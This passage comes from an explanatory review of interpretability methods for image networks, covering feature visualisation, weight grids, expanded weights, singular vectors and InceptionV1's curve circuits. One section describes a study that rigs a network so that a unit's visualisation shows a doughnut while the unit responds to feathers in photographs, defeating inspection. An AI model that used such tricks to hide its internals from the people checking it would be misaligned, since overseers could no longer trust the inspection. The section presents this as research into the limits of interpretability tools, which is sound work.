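where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. If the activation near the maximum is 1 − 4*a*² − 0.01*b*², changing *a* by 0.1 costs 0.04, while changing *b* by 0.1 costs 0.0001. The unit therefore tolerates changes in *b*. A non-zero mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one input depends on another, would also reveal a statistical interaction.

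This works only close to the maximum. A complex cell responds to a striped pattern and to its negative, but the straight path between them passes through a blank image, to which the cell does not respond. Red and green peppers are also too far apart for small changes to connect them.

A more basic difficulty is that deep networks built from convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and average pooling are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All the curvature is in the kinks where a ReLU turns on or off or a different input becomes the maximum. Researchers can instead measure changes over larger steps, but the result then depends on the step size.

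Cadena and colleagues note that methods based on quadratic features can identify complex cells but could miss other kinds of invariance. When they applied their own method to a small network trained to predict the responses of cells in monkey visual cortex, they found only simple and complex cells. A quadratic description may therefore be enough for those cells, but we can't conclude the same about a unit that responds to both produce and shopfronts.

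### Can people predict a unit's response?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether strongly exciting images help people predict how a unit will respond. They made two copies of photographs that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1 and covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

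Each participant saw either nine reference images for the unit, all of one type, or no reference images. The study covered units from nine layers and defined a unit's activation as the average over its feature map. Fifty crowdworkers did the task in each condition, and two of the researchers did it in every condition.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
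| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Top photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images and photographs | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |

The crowdworkers' figures have margins of 3 to 4 points. Synthetic images helped them a little, but no more than photographs did. Simple rules that ignore the unit came close to the crowdworkers' accuracy. Choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area.

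Performance depended heavily on the unit. People did well with a late unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but did worse than chance with one early unit. The square is also imprecise, since it can cover several features or only part of the important one. The study shows that these images give people little help in finding the region that matters. It did not test whether they help with other predictions, such as how a unit responds to a change of colour.

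### Networks with arbitrary pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's synthetic image can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They modified InceptionV1 so that a new unit *A* responds to feathers in photographs, while gradient ascent on it produces a doughnut. The modification uses the network's feather unit *F*, its doughnut unit *D*, and a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With a large constant *k*, the new units can compute

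$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

Suppose *k* is 100, *F* is 8 and *D* is 3. For a photograph, *B* is 0 and *C* is 8, so *A* copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, *B* is 3 and *C* is 0, so *A* copies the doughnut unit and the ascent makes the image look more like a doughnut. The researchers did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

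They also made all 512 units of a layer in ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, without using a classifier or changing the network's accuracy. The added units stay at zero for photographs and become active only when the activation exceeds anything that photographs produce, as it often does during gradient ascent. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a different kind of model, which predicts brain activity from images. They found that optimised images drove the predicted response of a face-selective area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face.

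Ordinary training is not expected to produce a doughnut circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised images that strongly excite its output units and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same category. A score of 1 means that a synthetic image resembles the photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other categories do. The scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

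This matters more for studying how features combine than for naming a unit. A synthetic "cat" may excite the cat unit through different early and middle features than a real cat does. Tracing those features would then explain how the network responds to the synthetic image, but not how it responds to real cats. The comparison covers only output units, whose images have to pass through the whole network, and images made for hidden units might do better.

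### What a maximum can and cannot determine

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least, and from those two activations. Predicting the midpoint of the two activations for a new image is never wrong by more than half the range between them. The researchers proved that no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if the user knows that the unit is piecewise linear.

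The difficulty appears even in units that only compute a weighted sum of their inputs. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of a window and a wheel, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and another computes 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both parts are fully present and their minimum of 0 when both are absent, so they have the same best and worst images. Yet a window alone gives 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second. The best and worst images therefore show which parts excite a unit, but not how much each part contributes.

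The theorem is about what such images can guarantee, so they may still be informative about many real units. It also assumes that the user sees only the two extremes. A varied batch of images, or photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, would narrow the possibilities.

### More natural pictures

Part of the problem is that older synthesis methods give unnatural images, especially for deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the standard method put far too much energy into fine detail when they applied it to a vision transformer. Their remedy starts from the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. They fix the magnitudes *r* at their average over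 real photographs and optimise only the phases φ:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓛 is the activation to maximise, 𝓕⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random crop with added noise. The method needs no penalty term because every candidate already has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph.

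The new images are more recognisable to other networks. When Fel and colleagues synthesised images for the categories of a ResNet, MobileNet, a separate classifier, identified 93% of them correctly, compared with 36% for the older method. They also ran a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' task with 174 people and three networks. Compared with showing no images, the new images roughly doubled or slightly more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, while the older images gave no significant improvement.

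All the units in that study were output units for categories such as "broccoli" and "peacock". A participant who recognises broccoli in a picture knows to look for broccoli, but a hidden unit has no category label to guide them. Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image may not explain a unit well. If a unit responds to an unnatural pattern, a method that permits only natural magnitudes may fail to show it.

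*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the comparison of internal paths. Its method starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites the unit, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in an earlier layer. For category outputs, the resulting images followed paths typical of real photographs, and on average they were closer to photographs of the category than those photographs were to one another. Without the penalty, the images drifted towards the paths of ordinary synthetic images. Exaggeration can also add things that were not in the photograph. Raising the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana changed the image markedly, although the iguana had inhibited that output. The paper therefore recommends masking the result with a heat map of the regions that influenced the original response.

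*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches distributions of activations instead of maximising a hidden unit's activation. It collects the 50 image patches that excite the unit most, then adjusts a synthetic image until the values in each earlier channel have a similar distribution to those from the patches. It weights the values by their estimated contribution to the unit, so that grass behind an animal doesn't enter the picture merely because it often appears in the patches.

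The method compares distributions by sorting the values in each channel, which discards their positions, as pooling does. The maps (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 2, 0) both become (0, 1, 2, 3). Other channels may still capture the arrangement, but the researchers report that local detail suffers and complex spatial arrangements remain difficult.

Researchers tested 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 by comparing synthetic images with the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. A score of 0.5 means that a synthetic image has an even chance of beating one of these photographs. Images from the researchers' own method scored 0.56, compared with 0.26 for Fel and colleagues' method and 0.31 for the older Fourier method. The latter two methods, which were designed to maximise activation, therefore usually did worse than the photographs on these units.

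In an occlusion task with 42 people and nine hidden units, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with Görgün and colleagues' images, 89% with Fel and colleagues' images and 87% with the older images. The study reports no result for people who saw no images. In a pilot by Fel and colleagues, such people could reach 83% when the occluding squares were in easy places, so the high scores may be due in large part to the task.

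Görgün and colleagues can also separate unrelated things that excite the same unit. They do this by clustering the unit's top patches first. One ResNet-50 channel responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, and their method produces a separate picture for each. Much of the content of these pictures comes from the photographs chosen at the start, as with Nguyen and colleagues' facets.

### Provisional names

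Researchers still use synthetic images alongside photographs. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for instance, illustrates features learned from a convolutional network's activations with an optimised image and the 20 dataset images that excite each feature most strongly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining synthetic images with photographs, and using the synthetic ones to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

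Researchers can use the images to give a unit a provisional name. If the synthetic images show windows above wheels and the top photographs show cars, "car" is a reasonable name. It helps researchers choose which earlier units to examine and which photographs to try next, such as a row of windows without wheels or an upside-down car. If the unit responds just as strongly to the windows alone, "car" is the wrong name, even if the synthetic image looks like a car.

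## Reading the weights that connect features

The units 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* from the last section have the same best and worst images, but you can tell them apart by reading their weights. Weights also stay the same from one photograph to the next, unlike activations, switches and ReLU masks.

*Visualizing Weights* notes that researchers had rarely examined weights beyond the first layer. To interpret a weight, they have to find out what both of the units it connects detect. They also have to deal with connections that run through other layers and with a great many weights. The 256 channels of mixed3a and the 480 of mixed3b alone form 122,880 pairs.

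### One grid for each pair of units

The method in *Visualizing Weights* ranks earlier channels by the size of their weights to a chosen unit and draws the weights from each of the strongest channels as a small grid. Next to each grid are pictures, usually synthetic images, of what the earlier and later units detect. The article compares these pictures to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program.

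For the car unit in mixed4c, the grids might look like this, with invented numbers:

$$\text{window: }\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{wheel: }\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

A window response of 1 in the top row and a wheel response of 1 in the bottom row contribute a total of 4 to the unit's input. An upside-down car, with the wheel on top and the window below, contributes −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Based on the grids, the unit should therefore not respond to upside-down cars. Whether a window alone is enough to activate the unit depends on the bias, which the grids don't include.

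Ranking channels by weight also ignores how active they usually are. A channel with a weight of 2 whose activation rarely exceeds 0.1 contributes less than one with a weight of 0.5 whose activation often reaches 1.

Researchers can also group the same weights by position. Each cell of the kernel has one weight for each earlier channel, and researchers can synthesise an image for that weighted combination of channels. For the car unit, this gives pictures of windows in the upper cells and wheels in the lower ones. The pictures give a compact overview, but a single picture can't represent a cell that responds to several very different things.

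Weight grids are less informative in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, where the weights form the stripes described in *Weight Banding* and so differ little between left and right.

Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, object that the pictures used as labels can themselves be hard to interpret, in which case the method "only moves the interpretability problem from weights to features". This is a fair criticism of any single grid, since the labels "window" and "wheel" are only as reliable as the evidence for them.

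Researchers can also use the weights to catch a wrong label. If the strongest inputs to a supposed car unit came from units for fur and ears, the label would be in doubt. The synthetic image for Geirhos and colleagues' modified feather unit is a doughnut, but tracing the weights would show that a doughnut unit and a feather unit both feed into it.

Labels are easiest to check near the input, where only a few layers separate a unit from the pixels. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families, such as curve detectors and colour-contrast detectors. The researchers based these families on synthetic images, photographs, and each unit's weights to the previous and next layers. They studied some units in depth but spent only a few minutes on many others, and they say they grouped some families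 for convenience.

### Dog heads facing left and right

Researchers can also use grids to trace a computation across several layers. Olah and colleagues traced the four-layer circuit that InceptionV1 uses to recognise dog heads whichever way they face. In three of the layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways excite the units at the end of the circuit, so those units respond to heads facing either direction.

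Suppose *l* is the evidence for a left-facing head and *r* is the evidence for a right-facing one. If the inhibition is complete, the circuit computes

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r),\qquad R=\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l),\qquad \text{head}=L+R$$

The result is 1 when one of *l* and *r* is 1 and the other is 0. If both are 1, the pathways inhibit each other and the result is 0. Olah and colleagues therefore compare the circuit to an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, although inhibition in a real network may be less complete.

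The positions in the grids fit this account. Some units in the circuit respond to a head with a neck, and a head excites them only if it is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the unit in regions that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can end up at the same point.

The mirrored pathways are evidence that InceptionV1 uses the arrangement of features despite its pooling layers. The network could have recognised dogs more simply, by adding up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they occur. Parts of a head also influence the final units by more direct routes. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account by editing the weights.

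A picture of the final unit would not reveal any of this. It might show a dog's head facing both ways at once, but a unit that responded to a jumble of dog parts could produce a similar picture.

### Multiplying through the layers in between

InceptionV1's larger kernels receive the previous module's channels only after a 1-by-1 convolution has compressed them into fewer bottleneck channels. These tend to be polysemantic, which makes them hard to label, so researchers skip them and calculate a direct weight from each channel *i* before the bottleneck to each output channel *o* after it:

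$$W_{h,w,i,o}=\sum_b K_{h,w,b,o}\,B_{b,i}$$

Here *B* holds the weights into the bottleneck channels *b*, and *K* holds the weights of the larger kernel. The result is an expanded weight. Olah and colleagues' grids for curves and dog heads show expanded weights.

The formula ignores the ReLU after the bottleneck. Suppose an earlier curve unit has weights of 0.5 and −0.5 to two bottleneck channels, whose weights to the later unit are 2 and −2. The expanded weight is 0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−2) = 2. But if the curve unit has an activation of 1 and there are no other active inputs or biases, the second bottleneck channel receives −0.5 and its ReLU outputs 0. The curve unit then adds only 1 to the later unit's total, rather than 2. The expanded weight is correct only when other inputs keep both bottleneck channels active.

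The same idea works for longer chains. For a convolution *W*₁ followed by a ReLU, max pooling and a second convolution *W*₂, the true derivative of the second convolution's output *y* with respect to the first one's input *x* is a product of matrices, and the expanded weights replace two of them:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=W_2\,P(x)\,D(x)\,W_1\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad W_{\text{exp}}=W_2\,A\,W_1$$

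The ReLU mask *D*(*x*) and *P*(*x*), which selects the maximum in each pooling window, both depend on the photograph. The expanded weights omit the mask and use a fixed matrix *A* in place of *P*(*x*). *Visualizing Weights* describes the general method as calculating gradients through the model while ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

### Replacing max pooling with an average

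The paired maps from earlier show what the replacement does. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the pooled values of a map's first and second pair, and suppose a later unit computes *y* = 2*p*₁ − *p*₂. With average pooling, each pooled value is half the sum of its pair, so the weights on the four original positions are always (1, 1, −½, −½).

With max pooling, they depend on which position holds the maximum in each pair:

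| Positions of the maxima | Weights on the four positions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (2, 0, −1, 0) |
| 1 and 4, as in (3, 1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0, −1) |
| 2 and 3, as in (1, 3, 2, 0) | (0, 2, −1, 0) |
| 2 and 4 | (0, 2, 0, −1) |
| Average of the four rows | (1, 1, −½, −½) |

If the four patterns are equally common, the average of the max-pooling weights equals the average-pooling weights, so average pooling is a natural replacement for max pooling. The patterns should be roughly balanced over many photographs because convolution treats all positions alike, so neither position in a pair has a built-in advantage.

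ProGamerGov (2020), a contributor to the PyTorch interpretability library Captum, wrote code for calculating expanded weights that can replace every max-pooling layer with average pooling and every ReLU with a layer that returns its input unchanged. When a reviewer asked whether the results matched OpenAI's original implementation in the library Lucid, ProGamerGov answered that the weights should be the same. This suggests that the original also uses averages, but the exchange includes no comparison of the two.

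Weights that are right on average can still be wrong for a particular map. For (3, 1, 0, 2), the true output is 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, while the averaged weights give 3. They are also wrong about the effect of removing a response. Deleting the 3 lowers the true output by 4, but the averaged weights predict a drop of 3. Deleting the 1 leaves the true output unchanged, but they predict a drop of 1.

Overlapping pooling windows, such as those in InceptionV1's main pooling layers, make the averaged weights uneven because some positions belong to two windows. If a unit gives three neighbouring pooled cells a weight of 1 each, its averaged weights on the seven original positions are (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1)/3. The larger weights at the third and fifth positions come from the overlap and are not evidence that the unit learned to favour those positions.

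*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* uses a different convention for the modules' pooling branches, in which a 1-by-1 convolution follows max pooling. It draws the convolution's weight *w* at every position in the pooling window, without dividing by the window's size. For a 3-by-3 window, each convention is correct in one extreme case:

| Responses in the window | True effect | Weight *w* at every position | Weight *w*/9 at every position |
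|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1, the rest 0 | *w* | *w* | *w*/9 |
| Nine 1s | *w* | 9*w* | *w* |

Copying the weight suits rare, isolated features, while averaging suits features that fill the window.

Averaging distorts the weights more when the expansion continues below the pooling layer. Suppose a kernel (1, −1) slides across three pixels and produces *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₃, and max pooling keeps the larger. The true weights on the pixels are (1, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1), depending on which difference is larger. Their average is (½, 0, −½), which gives the middle pixel no weight although it matters in both cases, and turns a sharp edge detector into a blurred one.

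This blurring may help explain why expanded weights across several layers often form smooth shapes that resemble pictures of electron orbitals, a pattern that *Visualizing Weights* reports but doesn't interpret. The article's example runs from a mixed3b unit back to the network's second convolution, with a max-pooling layer between them, so some of the smoothness could come from the averaging. Multiplying several kernels together can also produce smooth patterns.

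Researchers can often avoid the problem by not expanding through the pooling layer. Pooling keeps channels separate, so a pooled map of wheels is still a map of wheels and can keep its label. The weights after the pooling layer then show exactly how the later unit uses the pooled responses, but not where in each window a response came from.

### Black-and-white centres

Expanded weights work well when the connections along different paths reinforce each other. For example, the five strongest inputs from mixed3a to unit 208 in mixed3b are units that distinguish black-and-white regions from coloured ones. Multiplying the weights through one more layer, to the 3-by-3 convolution conv2d2, shows that these inputs together make unit 208 respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

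A black-and-white detector in mixed3a shows how a network can detect an absence. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour units. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* summarises the computation as "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)". A unit with a bias of 1 and two colour inputs, each with a weight of −1, computes ReLU(1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂). This is 1 for a grey patch and 0 once either colour's strength reaches 1.

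The linear approximation is wrong only when the total would fall below zero. If both colours are present, it gives −1 instead of 0, but the direction of each colour's influence is still correct. Treating the max-pooling layer between conv2d2 and mixed3a as an average should also cause little error here, because an even patch of colour gives similar responses throughout a pooling window, and the maximum of equal values is also their average.

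*Visualizing Weights* shows this case as a picture of 18 expanded weights, sorted into two groups. The picture is easy to understand, but the article doesn't measure how accurately these weights predict the unit's activation.

### High-low frequency detectors

Some units detect features that people wouldn't think to look for. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) names these units for spatial frequency, which is high in fine detail because brightness changes rapidly from one place to the next. Each unit responds most strongly when the change from detail to blur runs in a certain direction, and together they cover all directions.

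The weights suggest that the detectors get their preference for a direction by placing texture units that have no such preference on opposite sides of the kernel, rather than from earlier units that already have one. In one detector, nearly all the strong inputs from conv2d2 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of inputs recur in the other detectors, in different spatial arrangements.

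To summarise the groups, the researchers used one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that produced the pictures of weight banding. This time they required the channel patterns to be non-negative and allowed the spatial amounts to have either sign:

$$W_{x,c}\approx A_{x,H}\,P_{H,c}+A_{x,L}\,P_{L,c},\qquad P\ge 0$$

*P*_H combines units that respond to high frequencies, *P*_L combines units that respond to low frequencies, and *A* gives each combination's weight at position *x*. In a hypothetical detector with three columns, the high-frequency weights are (1, 0, −1) and the low-frequency weights are (−1, 0, 1). Fine detail on the left and a smooth area on the right give 1 + 1 = 2, while the mirror image gives −2. Fine detail across the whole width gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the detector responds to the change in texture.

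The researchers checked the labels with artificial patterns of different frequencies and angles. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. The check matters because synthetic images alone might have shown only one fine texture. The high-frequency factor also responded slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why synthetic images for the detectors contain those colours.

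InceptionV1's bottleneck could have made this result look neater than it is, because it forces the weights from many earlier channels through a small number of combinations, much as the factorisation does. However, the researchers found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and they report that the result also holds without such a bottleneck.

Two factors don't describe every connection. One input unit from conv2d2 already detects a contrast between two textures. A detector could have used that contrast directly, with positive weights from the unit in a stripe down the middle. Instead, the detector uses the unit as another high-frequency input.

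The article also says that removing the nonlinear steps is "not a great approximation" of the network's behaviour. It uses the resulting weights as a rough guide to how an earlier unit would influence the detectors if the units in between were active.

### When opposite cases cancel

High-low frequency detectors are mainly useful for finding the boundaries of objects. The researchers ranked the units in mixed3b by the overall strength of their weights from these detectors, and eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of them, unit 345, responds to vertical boundaries. Detectors that respond to fine detail on the left excite it strongly, and so do those that respond to fine detail on the right.

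Expanded weights miss this connection almost completely. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of fine detail on the left and right, and suppose the boundary unit computes

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

Dropping the ReLUs gives (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *a*) = 0, so both expanded weights are zero. Fine detail then appears to have no effect on the unit, even though a difference in fine detail activates it. *Visualizing Weights* gives an example from conv2d2, where a high-frequency unit has strong weights to the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, but its expanded weights to unit 345 are almost blank.

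The equation has the same form as the edge unit |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, whose deconvnet projection was also blank. It contains no pooling, and the cancellation would occur just as easily in a network with strided convolutions. The dog-head circuit also has this structure, with *l* and *r* in place of *a* and *b*. Expanding its weights across the mirrored pathways could therefore hide the inhibition that makes the circuit interesting, which researchers can see by reading the weights one layer at a time.

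Similar cancellation can occur near the input. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes second-layer units that respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Pairs of first-layer edge detectors that are negatives of each other excite each of these units, so much of each pixel's influence cancels in the expanded weights.

### Separating the cases

*Visualizing Weights* suggests three remedies but leaves them for later work. All three replace the single set of expanded weights with true gradients, which depend on the image.

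The simplest method is to calculate the gradient for one photograph. The boundary unit's gradient with respect to *a* and *b* is (1, −1) when only the left side has fine detail, and (−1, 1) when only the right side does. For the map (3, 1, 0, 2), the gradient of *y* = 2*p*₁ − *p*₂ is (2, 0, 0, −1), and its nonzero entries mark the responses the later unit received. These gradients are exact for small changes, but each describes only one case, like a projection made with switches.

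Gradients through max pooling can change abruptly when a different position becomes the maximum. The PyTorch forum post *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient* describes a substitute for max pooling that smooths the gradient. The substitute was needed to trace influence at specific positions, but the post reports that it was slow and prone to running out of memory.

Another remedy is to find the largest gradient that any image can produce between two units. This best case is 1 for both *a* and *b*, so the cancelled connection becomes visible again. For the paired maps, the best-case weights on the first two positions are both 2, but no map can produce both at once because only one position can determine the maximum. Best cases therefore show which influences are possible, but not how often they occur or whether they can occur together.

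The remaining option is to collect gradients from many images and factor them into a few typical patterns, so that each gradient is a sum of these patterns in different amounts. If the amounts must be non-negative, the gradients (1, −1) and (−1, 1) need two separate patterns, one for each direction of the boundary. If negative amounts are allowed, a single pattern can describe both gradients with opposite signs, and the two cases merge again.

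For max pooling, the same approach could group images by the positions of their maxima. That might show whether a unit depends on a few recurring arrangements or the position within each window has little effect on it. But a layer with thousands of windows has an enormous number of possible combinations, so this would work only if a small number of them accounted for most images.

### Small weights and mixed units

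Even when each weight is accurate, there are too many for anyone to look at them all. For each unit, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* lets readers inspect the 50 most strongly connected units in the previous layer. For a unit in mixed3b, this leaves out 206 of the 256 channels in mixed3a. *Visualizing Weights* says its authors don't know how much of the computation lies in this long tail of small weights.

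Many small weights can together matter more than a few large ones. Suppose five inputs have a weight of 1 and 500 others have a weight of 0.02. If every input has an activation of 1, the large weights contribute 5 and the small ones contribute 10. If the small weights have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically only about 0.45 in magnitude. A list of the largest weights looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart by calculating the unit's activation from the large weights alone and comparing it with the true activation on many photographs.

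Networks trained to have few non-zero weights would avoid the long tail, but conclusions about such networks may not apply to ordinary ones.

Weights are also hard to interpret when units are polysemantic. Unit 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues note that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, one set of weights effectively represents 25 connections. A large positive weight doesn't show which of the 25 the network uses.

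InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car unit in mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Someone who followed the strongest weights from the car unit might conclude that cars are evidence for dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that the network saves units this way, since a later layer can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover features spread across units, so that they can trace connections between features instead of units.

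Factorising the weights leaves fewer things to look at, as it did for the high-low frequency detectors, but the factors won't necessarily be easier to understand. For a boundary detector, the basic method groups detectors for fine detail on the left with detectors for fine detail on the right, because the unit has similar weights for both. Each unit also gets its own factors, so the results are hard to combine into a picture of the whole layer.

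### Singular vectors

Factorising all the units in a layer together avoids this last difficulty. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, do this with the singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent patterns. They flatten each kernel into a row of numbers. A layer with *d* units, *c* input channels and *k*-by-*k* kernels then becomes a matrix with *d* rows and *ck*² columns. Multiplying this matrix by a flattened patch of the input gives every unit's total at that position, apart from the bias. The decomposition is

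$$W=USV^{\mathsf T},\qquad W v_i=s_i u_i$$

Each *v*ᵢ, a column of *V*, is an input pattern that covers all the channels and positions in the kernel. The layer turns it into *u*ᵢ, a pattern of activity across the units, scaled by the singular value *s*ᵢ.

For a layer with the two kernels (3, 1) and (1, 3), the input patterns point in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer turns the patch (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. It therefore amplifies what the two positions have in common more than the difference between them.

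Instead of flattening the kernels, researchers can write a convolution as a matrix that acts on the whole image and repeats each kernel at every position. For the convolutional layers of VGG-16 after the first, this matrix has between 1.6 and 6.4 million singular values per layer, while the flattened-kernel matrix has between 64 and 512.

Praggastis and colleagues also compared the two versions using a measure that depends on how the singular values are distributed and that earlier research had linked to test accuracy. Across three families of ImageNet networks, the measure predicted accuracy considerably better when calculated from the compact version. This suggests that the compact version's singular values reflect something the networks learned, but not that a person could recognise the individual patterns.

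Some patterns are recognisable in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One pattern in its second convolutional layer, with a singular value of 1.41, matches black regions, especially those just to the left of a white stroke. Another, with a value of 0.88, matches mostly white patches with narrow black bands at the edges. The researchers again had to rely on synthetic images and top photographs in deeper layers, so Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' objection applies to singular vectors as well as units.

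Praggastis and colleagues connected the patterns to categories by averaging each pattern's signal over all positions and recording which patterns were strong in most images of a category. Some were strong in every category and others in only a few, which gives a rough hierarchy from general to specific features. In the seventh convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the synthetic images for patterns linked to animals had softer edges than those for patterns linked to vehicles. The averaging works like global average pooling, and the researchers acknowledge that it hides how concentrated a signal is in one part of the image.

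The example with two kernels also shows why singular vectors can be misleading. The units respond most to the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3), but the decomposition returns (1, 1) and (1, −1), because singular vectors must be perpendicular. For a family of detectors with overlapping patterns, such as curves at similar angles, the decomposition tends to return mixtures that no single unit detects.

The ReLU then mixes the directions that the decomposition separated. The patch (1, −1) gives (2, −2) before the ReLU and (2, 0) after it, and (2, 0) is an equal mixture of the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The decomposition describes one convolution at a time, so it also leaves out pooling.

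Praggastis and colleagues suggest that the decomposition could help with pruning, removing parts of a network that contribute little. Pruning would also test their assumption that the patterns with the largest singular values matter most. If so, deleting the patterns with the smallest values should hardly change the network's predictions, while deleting the same number with large values should change them a great deal.

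## Testing which features work together by removing and rebuilding them

Pruning can test a whole circuit as well as a set of singular vectors. If a group of units and weights produces a later unit's response, removing the group should stop the response, and keeping only the group should preserve it. Rebuilding is a more demanding test, in which researchers set a new network's weights by hand, following the proposed explanation, and check whether the new units behave like the originals. Researchers did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

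### Drawing curves for curve detectors

Ten units in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at its own orientation. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues drew curves with different radii and orientations, because photographs don't come with labels for these properties. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to every combination. Unlike images synthesised to excite a unit, these drawings also show what fails to excite it.

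The best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and the curve's colour made little difference. To check that the units didn't just respond to any line at the right angle, the researchers also drew corners. A corner activated a unit when one arm lay along the curve that the unit responds to most strongly, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner off.

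The units were also fragile. Some barely visible changes to a drawn curve changed the activation by several standard deviations.

Drawings that excite a unit far more than photographs do may not show what the unit normally responds to. Cammarata therefore sorted over 800 dataset images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise. A closer look revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves.

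*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes a similar experiment with shapes from studies of V4, an area of the visual cortex. A model of V4 cells based on the curvature of outlines also fit some of the network's units, and these units responded similarly when a shape changed position.

### Setting the weights by hand

The curve circuit starts with small edge detectors. Later units combine edges into lines and early curves, and the mixed3b units combine those into full curves. At each step, the large positive weights lie along the shape that the later unit detects. For instance, Olah and colleagues found that the 5-by-5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation has strong positive weights along an arc.

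A hypothetical arch detector shows why this works. It has a bias of −2 and a weight of 1 for each of three features: rising lines on the left, horizontal lines at the top, and falling lines on the right. An arch matches all three and gives 3 − 2 = 1. A straight horizontal line matches only the second and gives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of a network's curve-detecting circuit by building an artificial version. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, reports that the artificial circuit has around 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers set them without looking at the original network. This was feasible because the curve detectors and many of the units that feed them are approximately rotated copies of one another. Shah estimates that this reduces how much researchers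 have to understand by a factor of about 50.

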